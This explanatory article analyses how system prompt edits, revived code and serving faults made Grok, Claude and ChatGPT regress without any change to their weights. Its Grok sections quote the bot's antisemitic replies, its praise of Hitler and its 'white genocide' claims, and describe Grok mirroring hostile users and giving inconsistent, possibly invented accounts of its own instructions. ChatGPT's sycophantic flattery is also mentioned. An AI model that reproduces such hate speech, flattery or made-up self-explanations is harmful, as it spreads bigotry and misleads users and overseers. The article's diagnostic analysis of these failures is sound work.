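# Chatbot failures reintroduced through system prompt and serving infrastructure changes

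## How can a chatbot change when its model has not?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok consists of a large language model and the software around it. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a company sets by training and which stay fixed until the company trains the model again. The surrounding software determines what text reaches the model, which machine runs it and what happens to the reply, and engineers change that software often. When a chatbot loses a behaviour or a level of quality that it used to have, engineers call the loss a regression. A change to the software can cause a regression even if the weights stay exactly the same.

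Several public chatbot failures between February 2025 and April 2026 happened without a change to the model. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, misbehaved in February, May and July 2025. In the worst cases, it brought up "white genocide" in unrelated replies and praised Hitler. Server faults degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude in August and September 2025, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, got worse in March and April 2026.

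A chatbot can change while its model stays the same, because the model file is only one of the things that determine a reply. In April 2024 some users complained that Claude 3 had declined since its launch. Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied that every server loaded the same unchanging file and ran the same software, and that "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen" (quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, 2024). Clinton may well have been right about that complaint, but his argument fails as a general one. Seventeen months later, Anthropic published an account of three server faults that had degraded Claude.

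### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a user asks a programming assistant to fix a bug. The request first reaches the harness, the product code around the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this stage in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The user's sentence is a small part of what the model receives. Codex adds a list of tools the model may call, instructions written for the particular model, a description of the files and network access available, any standing instructions the user has saved, and the name of the current folder. If the model requests a tool, such as one that reads a file, the harness runs it, appends the result to the text and queries the model again. The text grows with each step, but a model can handle only so many tokens (words or parts of words) at once, so the harness eventually replaces the history with a shorter substitute. A programmer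 can change what the model receives by changing any of these steps.

The system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions to the model, comes before the user's message. Its priority matters more than its position. Bolin explains that in OpenAI's scheme every item has a role, and the roles have a fixed order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant. A sentence in the system message therefore carries more weight than the same sentence typed by a user.

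A router then picks a server, and servers can use different chips. In 2025 Anthropic ran Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's graphics processors and Google's TPUs. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), each platform requires its own optimisations, under a standard meant to give users the same quality on all of them. Anthropic now uses AMD chips as well. Its co-founder Tom Brown said in an investor video, which Willison transcribed, that each chip "needs its own tailored software stack".

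On the server, the software turns the text into tokens, and the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Another piece of code, the sampler, then chooses one. Claude's servers use top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, discards the rest, and draws at random from those it kept. The software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the computation again for the next one.

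Filters come last, and some act before the reply is complete. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers a family of models released in July 2026. It describes classifiers that monitor the two larger models while they generate an answer and can stop an unsafe answer partway. Other software scans certain conversations and blocks unsafe output in real time. OpenAI switched these safeguards off when it tested for disallowed content, to measure the model's own behaviour. That is a sensible way to test a model, but it means that the published scores don't measure the system the public uses, which includes the safeguards.

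### What changed: the weights, the prompt or the machinery?

A compact way to write all this is to treat the reply as a random draw from a probability distribution:

y ~ p(y | s, x; θ)

Here y is the reply, s the system prompt, x the conversation (including whatever the harness has added to it or cut from it) and θ the weights. Because the model produces one token at a time, the probability of a whole reply is a product:

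p(y | s, x; θ) = p(y₁ | s, x; θ) × p(y₂ | s, x, y₁; θ) × p(y₃ | s, x, y₁, y₂; θ) × …

Every token depends on the tokens before it, so one odd choice early on can send the rest of the answer somewhere else.

Retraining changes the model's weights θ, and editing the system prompt changes s. A change to the harness usually alters x, for instance by dropping part of the history. A serving fault can make the reply worse without changing θ, s or x, because the hardware computes the output distribution p incorrectly or the sampler draws from it incorrectly.

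The last case is the least intuitive, so here is an example with invented numbers. After the words "The capital of France is", the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.95, "the" 0.03 and "located" 0.015, with the remaining 0.005 spread over all other tokens. With a threshold of 0.99, the sampler keeps those three tokens and picks "Paris" about 95 times in 100. If a bug deletes the most probable token just before the draw, only "the" and "located" remain, and the sampler picks "the" two times in three. The user never gets "Paris", even though the model's weights are unchanged and still give it a probability of 0.95.

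These layers also differ in how fast anyone can change them. In April 2025, after a retrained model made ChatGPT flatter its users, OpenAI edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night, then began restoring the previous model on Monday, which took about 24 hours, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Training new weights takes much longer than restoring existing ones, and OpenAI had shipped five major updates of the model in roughly a year. The episode may not have been purely a model failure, since an OpenAI employee quoted by Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, said that the launch system message had unintended effects too.

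Repairs to the serving stack fall somewhere in between, depending on how many machines and platforms the fault affects. Anthropic corrected one routing error on 4 September 2025 and finished rolling out the fix on 18 September.

One reason companies put rules in the system prompt is that they can change them quickly. OpenAI uses the system prompt to tell a model operating a computer when it must ask the user for confirmation, partly so that the company can update this policy rapidly if a problem turns up.

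These changes also differ in who can make them. Retraining needs a research team and a lot of computing power, and at OpenAI in 2025 a candidate model then went through automated evaluations, hands-on checks by experts, safety tests and a trial on a small number of users. Infrastructure engineers manage the serving stack. A system prompt is text, so in principle anyone with permission to edit the file can alter the responses millions of people get. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, a guide for outside developers, recommends storing prompts in the application's code, testing them before a change and releasing them in stages. OpenAI's *Prompting* adds review by colleagues and a version history that allows a rollback. This advice treats a prompt edit as a software release, which seems right given what an edit can do, but people can still edit a text file without following it.

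### How an old failure comes back

If an operator deletes a sentence from the system prompt that produces bad replies, the replies improve, but the model's weights don't change, and it would still respond to that sentence in the same way. If a copy survives in an old branch of the code or an unused template, a later release can put the sentence back into the prompt, and the failure returns in full. Grok's July 2025 failure is the prominent case, which xAI blamed on an update that had revived old code.

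A failure can also return when someone removes a workaround that had hidden a fault without fixing it. In December 2024, Anthropic worked around a bug that occasionally made its sampler drop a token it should have kept. In August 2025, its engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause, and this exposed a deeper bug that the workaround had been masking. Prompts can serve as workarounds too. Before GPT-5.6, OpenAI deployed models with extra cautionary instructions to keep them from overwriting users' data. For GPT-5.6, it built this caution into the model through training. If someone had removed the instructions from one of the earlier products, some of the overwriting would probably have returned.

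New instructions can also override trained behaviour. When a company trains a model out of a bad habit, it lowers the probability of certain replies under the kinds of prompt it trains and tests on, but does not necessarily remove the model's ability to produce them. In the notation above, p(y | s, x; θ) can be tiny for every system prompt the company has tried and large for one it has not, with the same θ throughout. Companies also train their models to give system-level text priority over the user's, so the text that is easiest to edit also has the most authority. Grok's "white genocide" replies in May 2025 followed a prompt edit.

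The decline of Claude Code was a regression, but it came from new faults rather than the return of old ones. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes: a lower default for how much the model reasons before answering, a bug that kept discarding its earlier reasoning, and a new line in the system prompt that limited the length of its replies. The distinction matters for testing, because a test written after one incident has a good chance of catching the same failure again but may be useless against a new one.

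Offensive output is also easier to detect than a decline in quality. A chatbot that praises Hitler does harm in a single reply, one screenshot is enough to show that something has gone wrong, and outsiders tend to notice within hours. A decline in quality means that worse answers become more frequent, which is hard to see in any one reply. Good models also make mistakes, sampling is random, and a programmer who gets a slightly worse answer has no better one to compare it with. Anthropic found the first complaints about Claude Code hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and its own evaluations did not initially reproduce the problem. Such a decline can continue for weeks while users argue about whether they are imagining it.

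### Fixed versions for developers, a changing product for everyone else

That argument arises partly because companies sell the same model in two forms. Developers use an API, which lets their software send requests to the version of the model they specify. Everyone else opens an app and gets whatever the company is running that day.

Developers get a fairly strong promise that a model will not change under the same name. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each model ID refers to one fixed snapshot, and an updated version gets a new ID. Similar-looking names can work differently, though. "claude-sonnet-4-6" is itself a fixed snapshot, whereas "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias that points to the most recent dated snapshot of that version. OpenAI's practice is much the same. When it cut the price of its o3 model in June 2025, its research manager Ted Sanders denied that the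 weights had changed and said that a changed model would get a new name in the API, since silent changes would be "very annoying to API customers". Willison (2025) recorded that Sanders made one exception for "chatgpt-4o-latest", whose name signals that the model behind it can change. Providers have a commercial reason to keep versions fixed, since a developer who has tested a product against one version does not want to learn from customers that the model has changed.

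App users get no such promise. Anthropic periodically updates the system prompt of its Claude apps, but those updates do not apply to the API, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*. It publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, which covers some chats with web search turned off, but does not publish the versions for other chats. OpenAI can also change the model itself while keeping its name. *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol for ordinary ChatGPT conversations on 6 August 2026 but not for its Work and Codex products, so the same name then referred to two versions. This approach is defensible for a consumer product, since most people want it to improve without having to pick a version number, but users cannot tell from the outside whether s, x or θ has changed.

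The developer's guarantee fixes θ, and the developer controls much of s, but the provider still runs the serving infrastructure. Anthropic says the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change under a fixed ID, and tells developers who notice a difference in a previously stable model that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause. The developer also does not always control the whole prompt. Bolin notes that OpenAI's server supplies the content of the system message. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a developer objected to system text that set a tone and a level of detail for applications that needed neither. That is one person's complaint, though it fits Bolin's description of how the server builds a prompt.

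Still, comparing the app with the API helps with diagnosis. If the app gets worse while the same model behaves normally through the API, the weights are unlikely to be the cause, and the search can start with the harness and the system prompt. With the Claude Code faults, the API was unaffected and all three causes were in the product around the model.

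## Why did Grok bring up "white genocide" in unrelated replies in May 2025?

Someone edited Grok's system prompt. xAI acknowledged this the day after the replies appeared, but did not publish the edit or name the person who made it. It had given a similar explanation for a smaller incident three months earlier.

### The February edit

xAI released its Grok 3 model in February 2025, and Musk promoted it as "maximally truth-seeking". Some of its first answers embarrassed the company. When users asked who deserved the death penalty, Grok named Trump and Musk. xAI added a line to the prompt to stop such answers and promised a permanent fix once it had found the cause, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). Grok also named Musk as a leading spreader of misinformation.

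Within days, users found another new line in the system prompt, which told Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* describes how a user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of the line and still got Grok to mock both men for their posts. The line restricted Grok's sources but could not remove what the model had already learned.

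Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed that the line was real. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports his explanation that an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, and that xAI reverted it as soon as users pointed it out. Babuschkin said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and that Musk "was not involved at any point".

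Babuschkin also said that code reviewers had missed the change, according to eWeek. xAI would have needed a way to enforce review if the employee had bypassed it, but a stricter review if reviewers had seen the edit and let it through. Babuschkin nevertheless thought the system was working as it should, since users could read the prompt and had caught the problem. But the prompt included an instruction never to display it, as The Decoder pointed out, so users had caught the edit by extracting text that Grok was meant to withhold.

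Grok's earlier answers did not fully return after the reversal. In April, The Decoder asked Grok 2 and Grok 3 who spread the most misinformation on X and found that they no longer named Musk or Trump, even when the question was rephrased. xAI said the prompt had not changed, but The Decoder suspected further training or some other control on the server (*xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*, 2025). These were one outlet's informal tests, and a change in Grok's search results could also have altered its answers. Still, restoring a prompt does not guarantee that a chatbot's earlier behaviour will return.

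### What happened on 14 May

Users of X, Musk's social network, can tag Grok in a thread to get a public reply. At about 3:15 AM Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt for this reply bot. Grok then began adding remarks about South Africa to answers on other subjects.

"White genocide" is a conspiracy theory about a plot to exterminate white people, in this case white South African farmers. South African police data suggest that farm attacks affect all racial groups and that theft is the usual motive (Nolan and Smith, 2025, *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*). Many of Grok's replies also mentioned the anti-apartheid song "Kill the Boer" ("Boer" is a word for a white farmer).

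Grok typically answered the question and then changed the subject. When a baseball podcast asked about the shortstop Gunnar Henderson, Grok gave a statistic for his season and then immediately discussed farm murders, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?*. Another user asked Grok to explain a post by Pope Leo XIV in terms of the video game Fortnite. Grok gave advice about dropping weapons and building a base, then added a passage on "Kill the Boer". TechCentral reported that Grok told a third user that switching enterprise software was like swapping a Lego castle for wooden blocks, then turned to South Africa a few sentences later.

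Grok sometimes ignored the question entirely. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photograph from a dog show and asked, "is this true?" Grok's answer began with the claim of white genocide, according to Newsday (2025). When other users complained that a reply was off-topic, Grok apologised and then brought up white genocide again.

News outlets reported that the episode lasted "a few hours" or "several hours", but xAI did not say when it reversed the edit. 404 Media describes the replies as continuing all afternoon. Even if that means afternoon on the US East Coast, the edit had already been live for nearly six hours by noon. By Thursday the replies appeared to have stopped, and many had been deleted. When Fortune magazine asked about white genocide that day, Grok called it a "widely debunked claim".

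xAI published its explanation late on Thursday. In the statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces, the company blamed an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic". It said that the change violated its policies and that its existing code review for prompt changes "was circumvented in this incident". It made three promises:

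- to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could review and comment on every change;
- to add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review;
- to set up a 24/7 monitoring team for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

These measures concern the rules for changing the prompt and the people watching the output, which is reasonable because xAI had nothing to retrain. xAI published the prompts at once, as it had promised, but this did not prevent Grok from praising Hitler in July. Its second promise, to add checks on prompt changes, mostly restated a rule it already had, and the company did not describe the new checks.

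### How strong is the evidence for a prompt edit?

xAI had an interest in how people understood the incident, so its word alone would not settle the matter. But outside researchers had already pointed to the prompt before the company explained itself. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media that a careful change to the weights would have taken much longer and would have affected only relevant questions. Text placed in front of every message could affect all of them. Golbeck noticed that the replies kept making nearly identical points, although chatbot output normally varies, and concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the response.

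Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also pointed to the system prompt but raised other possibilities. Further training on a small set of examples can make a model apply a new pattern everywhere. Engineers can also amplify a concept inside a model, as Anthropic did in 2024 with a demonstration version of Claude that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. Either method could have made Grok repeatedly bring up one topic, but both take more work than editing a system prompt, and neither fits xAI's statement.

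A short instruction of this kind can be enough to produce such replies. Foulds, Feldman and Pan report in *Grok's 'white genocide' responses show how generative AI can be weaponized* that independent researchers got similar responses by prefacing ordinary prompts with text that told the model to treat the genocide claims as true and to cite "Kill the Boer". Many different wordings might have the same effect, so this result can't identify the one in Grok's prompt.

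It is also uncertain where the instruction was placed. Before xAI's statement, Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, suggested that a separate program with access to web and X search had received it. Landymore's *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants* describes Fraser's account, in which this program wrote a "Post Analysis" that the harness inserted into the text Grok read. The bad text would then have been in the conversation x and not in the system prompt s. xAI's reference to the bot's "prompt" more naturally suggests an edit to the system prompt, but the company gave no technical details. If Fraser was right, publishing the system prompt alone would not have exposed the change.

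### What Grok's own explanations can show

The most widely circulated wording of the instruction came from Grok itself. Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist at Princeton, shared an exchange in which Grok gave what it called the verbatim instruction, which told it to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real and to reflect that view in its replies "even if the query is unrelated". Such an instruction would explain the episode, but Tufekci warned that Grok might have made it up, since language models can easily invent a plausible cause when asked to explain strange behaviour. Grok also cited users' posts and news reports as evidence of tampering, so it may have been repeating other people's guesses.

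Grok's explanations were also inconsistent. Its reply to Fortune was that xAI had "explicitly directed" it to accept the "white genocide" narrative. When CNBC asked whether it was programmed to promote white genocide, it answered no, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

Still, these replies have some value as evidence, because a model can copy from its system prompt, and the line that users extracted in February turned out to be genuine. One reply from 14 May is especially hard to dismiss. A user asked whether Robert F. Kennedy Jr. spread misinformation, and Grok said, without being asked about its instructions, "I'm instructed to accept white genocide as real" (quoted in Thompson, 2025, *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Faces Backlash Over White Genocide Claims*). This is decent evidence that some such instruction existed, but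 poor evidence of its exact wording. It is almost no evidence of who wrote the instruction, since a prompt does not normally name its author.

Grok also told several people that the instruction conflicted with the evidence. It wrote to Fortune that the order "conflicted with my core design", and it gave Guardian staff much the same answer, which Carrigan (2025) quotes. Grok cannot inspect its own weights, and xAI advertised it as truth-seeking, so "my core design" may simply repeat the company's description rather than show that trained behaviour was resisting a bad prompt.

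The off-topic replies are better evidence. In the HBO reply, Grok said it was sceptical of both sides. It ended the Henderson reply by noting that mainstream analyses had found no conclusive evidence of genocide. If the instruction was really to accept the claim, Grok raised the topic but only partly followed the instruction in its conclusions. Training could explain this, because the model had presumably learned from many texts that reject the claim, which would make a denial likely even under an instruction to the contrary.

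Grok's hedged answers could have other explanations. The instruction that Grok gave Tufekci also required it to acknowledge the complexity of the issue, and a model could hedge simply by obeying that. The instruction may also have conflicted with another part of the prompt, with training playing little part, since the version on GitHub that Thursday included the words "You are extremely skeptical". Grok also did not always hedge. The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Short Circuits With White Genocide Rants* quotes a reply in which Grok told a user that distrust of "mainstream denials" was warranted and recommended "voices like Musk".

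Distinguishing these explanations would require running the same weights on the same questions with and without the edit, then removing the edit's sentences one at a time. Outsiders can't do that without its text. They have only screenshots of replies that people found striking enough to share, and Landymore could not verify all of those. Despite any resistance, Grok still brought up the subject in answers about baseball.

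### The Holocaust replies

On 15 May, a user asked Grok how many Jews the Nazis had killed. According to The Independent, Grok cited historical records for a figure of around six million, then said it was sceptical of the number because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". It also condemned the genocide and called its scale undeniable. Extensive evidence, including Nazi records, supports the six million figure.

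Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s AI Bot Grok Claims ‘Unauthorized Change’ Led to Holocaust Denial* (2025) quotes a later Grok reply that blamed an unauthorised change on 14 May for making it "question mainstream narratives" and claimed that xAI had corrected this by 15 May. Another reply, quoted by Futurism, defended the original answer as "nuanced, not skeptical".

Reports differ on whether xAI itself gave this explanation. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* attributes it to the company, while The Decoder wrote on 19 May that xAI had not clarified whether the two incidents were connected. The other coverage quotes explanations only from Grok's posts, so the link between the incidents is best treated as unconfirmed.

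The ordinary prompt is another possible cause. The version published that Thursday instructed Grok to be extremely sceptical and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". A model could apply that advice to the Holocaust without any rogue edit. If that happened, reversing the edit would not have removed the problem. By 21 May Grok was answering questions about both the Holocaust and South Africa from mainstream academic sources, but The Decoder's check could not show which change, if any, was responsible.

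### Who was unauthorised?

xAI blamed a modification to Grok's prompt but did not say who made it. It mentioned employees only when it promised to stop them from changing the prompt without review. Many reports described the culprit as a rogue employee, a phrase that appeared in Grok's own replies. It is plausible that a lone employee made the change, which would match xAI's account of the February incident.

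Others suspected Musk, who had long promoted the claim about South Africa. The day before the edit, Musk had shared a video of white crosses that supposedly commemorated murdered white farmers, and Grok had told users that the crosses commemorated farmers of every race. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* argued that this gave Musk a motive, but acknowledged that it had no proof and that employees might have acted to please him. The time of the edit is weak evidence of who made it, since 3:15 AM in California was early afternoon in Qatar, where Musk was about to land.

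On either reading, xAI's controls were too weak to stop one person, or a few, from changing what Grok told the public, even though a similar edit had caused a scandal three months earlier. The testing must also have been poor. Riedl said that if the system prompt was the cause, xAI had deployed it without sufficient testing, and a few questions about baseball or television would probably have revealed the fault.

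The two readings call for different remedies. Requiring a second person's approval can stop a junior engineer from acting alone, but it does much less to stop an owner or senior manager who can order the approval. Renée DiResta, a researcher of online manipulation, argued in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this* that owners will always build some of their values into chatbots, and that the public should at least be able to see those values. DiResta welcomed the plan to publish Grok's prompts but cautioned that it could be "transparency theater".

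## What made Grok praise Hitler in July 2025?

According to xAI, an update to the software around Grok's reply bot on X put retired instructions back into its prompt. The timing supports this explanation, since the update went live late on 7 July 2025 and Grok spent much of the next day posting antisemitic remarks, praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler", after a version of Hitler in the video game Wolfenstein 3D.

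About a day before the update, xAI had also edited the bot's published system prompt to tell it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, and many early reports blamed this edit. The two changes are easy to confuse because both gave the bot instructions about political correctness within 31 hours. xAI made the edit deliberately and in public, but it described the return of the old instructions as an accident, and outsiders could not see that change.

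### The published edit and the code update

In June, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence had recently been more common than left-wing violence, and Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media". He then asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that the replies included claims that COVID-19 vaccines had killed millions of people and that Michelle Obama is a man. On 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly".

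xAI published the prompt edit at 7:01 PM Eastern time on Sunday 6 July, according to *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*. One new line told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Another said that it "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as it could substantiate them well. The May prompt had only warned Grok against deferring blindly to mainstream authority or media. Lucas Hansen, a programmer and co-founder of the nonprofit CivAI, considered the July wording more aggressive, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*. Hansen dated the edit to Monday, but the report that gives the exact minute is probably the better guide.

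The code update followed at about 11 PM Pacific time on Monday. xAI (2025) described it as a change to an "upstream code path", meaning software that prepares the bot's input before the model runs. The update activated old code that added eleven retired instructions to the prompt. Engineers noticed bad replies the next morning but did not switch the bot off until about 3:13 PM, at least three hours later.

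| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| Sunday 6 July, 4:01 PM | xAI publishes the "politically incorrect" line |
| Monday 7 July, about 11 PM | The code update brings back the retired instructions |
| Tuesday 8 July, morning | xAI notices the bad replies and starts to investigate |
| Tuesday 8 July, about 3:13 PM | xAI disables the bot on X |
| Tuesday 8 July, late | xAI deletes the "politically incorrect" line |
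| Wednesday 9 July | xAI releases Grok 4 |
| Friday 11 July, late | xAI publishes its explanation |

### What Grok posted

The best-known exchange involved an X account named Cindy Steinberg, apparently run by a troll. The account had called children who died in a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas "future fascists". Maginative (2025) reports that when a user asked Grok to identify a person in a screenshot, Grok named Steinberg and added, "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say". "Every damn time" is an antisemitic meme about Jewish surnames.

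When users asked what the phrase meant, Grok wrote that people with surnames like Steinberg "keep popping up in extreme leftist activism". A user then asked which twentieth-century figure would be best at dealing with the problem, and Grok answered, "Adolf Hitler, no question." When another asked why Hitler would be effective, Grok replied that he would round people up, take away their rights and use camps.

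Grok also insulted Turkey's president and several Polish politicians. Turkey blocked some of its content, and Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission. A planned partnership between xAI and the US government did not go ahead, according to 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*.

At around 6 PM Eastern time, shortly before the shutdown, Grok called its posts "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration". This contradicts xAI's later account, which involves no change of model. About an hour later, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), the Grok account posted that xAI had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". That sounds like a filter on the bot's output, but xAI did not list one among the fixes it published on Friday.

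### How the retired instructions could produce hate speech

Most of the eleven instructions look harmless. They told Grok to reply in the language of the post, leave out links, admit when it was guessing and not promise the user any action. Others told it to be "maximally based" (internet slang for holding opinions without caring who objects) and extremely sceptical of mainstream authority and media. At least one of the retired instructions, the one about scepticism, had already been in the prompt that xAI published in May.

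xAI looked for the cause with ablations, which means removing parts of the prompt and checking how the replies change. Each version of the prompt needs many replies, since a single clean answer could be luck. xAI blamed three lines:

- one said that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct";
- one told it to understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and reflect that in its response;
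- one told it to reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and not repeat information from the post.

The instruction to reflect a thread's tone was risky on X because Grok reads the threads in which users tag it, and some are full of hate. Telling it to reflect the tone of such a thread is close to telling it to write hate speech. The same instruction would pose little risk in a customer service bot. xAI said that Grok had prioritized matching earlier posts in a thread over responding responsibly or refusing.

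The effect can also build on itself, because Grok's reply y becomes part of the conversation x that the model reads the next time someone tags it in the thread. Once Grok has hinted at something about a surname, a user can ask it to explain, and an answer consistent with the hint will be worse than the original remark. The Steinberg exchange escalated in roughly this way.

The instruction not to repeat information may also have contributed. Another retired line barred "obvious or simple reactions", and together the two instructions required Grok to add something of its own to a post. In the screenshot exchange, the user had asked only who the person was, and Grok added the antisemitic content.

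There is some independent evidence that Grok tended to copy its users. In *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million posts from X conversations involving Grok between March and October 2025. They reviewed 366 replies that software had flagged as toxic and found that two common triggers were users telling Grok to play a character and Grok mirroring a hostile user's tone. In one case, a user swore at Grok while asking why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water. Grok correctly explained that heat affects the muscle proteins, and swore back. If Grok already tended to do this, an explicit instruction to match the tone of a post would plausibly make the mirroring much worse.

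xAI did not publish the results of its ablations, so nobody outside the company knows how many threads it tested, how often Grok produced hate speech with all the lines in place, or how much each deletion reduced it. It is also unclear whether any of the three lines could have caused the failure alone. Deleting lines one at a time can mislead, because if either of two lines is enough to cause a problem, removing only one will appear to make no difference.

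### Was the published edit to blame as well?

xAI's explanation doesn't mention the "politically incorrect" line from 6 July, although the line was in the published prompt during the whole failure. A proper test would compare four versions of the bot: one with neither change, one with only the published edit, one with only the retired instructions, and one with both. Outsiders can observe three of these, roughly, by looking at what Grok posted at different times.

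For about 31 hours, Grok ran with the published edit and without the retired instructions. Users complained during this period that Grok had shifted to the right, but the reported posts praising Hitler date from 8 July, after the code update. This is fairly good evidence that the edit was not enough to cause the failure. One report, *Grok will no longer call itself Hitler*, describes a "multi-day series of tirades", but that description may include some milder replies from the weekend.

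Neither explanation easily accounts for those weekend replies. Before xAI published the edit, Grok had already told a user that "Jewish executives" dominated the major film studios and that critics linked this to "progressive ideologies" in films. *‘Improved’ Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood’s ‘Jewish executives’* (Ha, 2025) covered these replies on 6 July, the day before the code update. The edit may have been live before it was public, because xAI updated its public prompt repository by hand, as *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (Willison, 2025) points out. Otherwise, something else must have produced the replies, possibly an unpublished change behind Musk's announcement on 4 July. In either case, Grok's antisemitic replies began before the retired code went live and became far more extreme afterwards.

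The retired instructions are the best-supported trigger, but the published edit may well have strengthened their effect, since it pushed Grok in a similar direction. Only xAI could have tested the retired instructions without the edit, and it has not said whether it did. The edit seems to have had some effect on Grok's politics, because a New York Times test, described in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, found that xAI's July prompts moved many answers to the right.

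xAI itself deleted the line late on 8 July, according to *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing “woke filters”*. Perhaps its engineers suspected the line, or perhaps the company just wanted it gone while the press was reading the prompt. News outlets that blamed the edit that week were making a reasonable guess, since xAI did not disclose the code update until Friday.

### Musk's two explanations

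Compliance with users may explain some of Grok's replies, but not all of them. On 9 July, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". The question about a twentieth-century figure looks like bait, and a better chatbot would have refused it. But Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some of Grok's replies contained Nazi references that no user had asked for.

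Compliance also doesn't explain why the failure happened on 8 July. People on X had been baiting Grok for months, and it did not always comply. In a conversation that Migliarini and colleagues reproduce, a user asked how a cartoon character would handle "jewish subversion" once she was queen. Grok answered cheerfully about the cartoon and dismissed the rest as "conspiracy stuff". If Grok became more compliant on 8 July, something must have caused the change, and the retired instructions are an obvious candidate. Musk's remark is therefore compatible with xAI's account but adds little to it.

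Musk's second explanation is harder to reconcile with xAI's statement that the cause of the failure was "independent of the underlying language model". On 12 July, hours after that statement, Musk wrote that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both a left-wing chatbot and MechaHitler. He said he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning the underlying language model. He promised that the next version of that model would be much better.

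### What xAI's claim of independence leaves out

xAI's claim is probably true of what changed. The company said that no other service using its models was affected, and it found the fault in the text that the bot's software added to the prompt. If the weights alone had been responsible, the same behaviour should have turned up elsewhere. In the earlier notation, the update changed s and left θ alone.

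But the replies also depended on θ. The retired instructions don't mention Jews, surnames or Hitler, so that content had to come from the model's training or from X posts in its input. Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, told Czopek that Grok was trained partly on X posts, which often contain misinformation and conspiracy theories. Another model given the same eleven instructions might have written something rude without recommending Hitler. xAI could have checked this by running the instructions with other models, but it did not report such a test. Outsiders can't easily judge the model's part because xAI released little about its training data or methods, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* points out.

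Knowing how Grok behaved when the retired instructions were current would also help explain the failure, but xAI has not said when they were in use. If Grok followed all of them for weeks without praising Hitler, something else must have changed by July, such as the weights, the rest of the prompt or the threads that users showed it. If Grok misbehaved then too, xAI had left in its code instructions that it knew were dangerous.

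xAI's description of its tests has a gap as well. Before it connects a new model to the bot, it evaluates the model, then tests the whole bot, including the system prompt, on the kinds of users it meets on X. Those tests sound sensible, but they are tests for a new model. A code update does not involve one, and xAI did not say that the July update had gone through any of them. After the failure, it said that it had added "pre-release processes", but it did not describe them.

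The measures xAI had announced in May did not help much either, because they dealt with employees editing the prompt, and in July old code had added the text. Publishing the prompt could not have exposed the problem in advance, since Willison searched the published history for the line about offending people who are politically correct and found that it had never been there. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) write in *Who Controls the Conversation?* that xAI blamed "unauthorized changes" for the July failure, but xAI gave that explanation in May and blamed its own update in July.

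xAI deleted the retired instructions, removed the old code and rebuilt the system around it. It also replayed the posts and threads that had set Grok off, to check that the bot now handled them properly. Removing the code is the most durable of these repairs, since a later update cannot reactivate code that no longer exists. It does nothing about the model's willingness to write such things when a prompt encourages it.

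### Grok 4 and the MechaHitler meme

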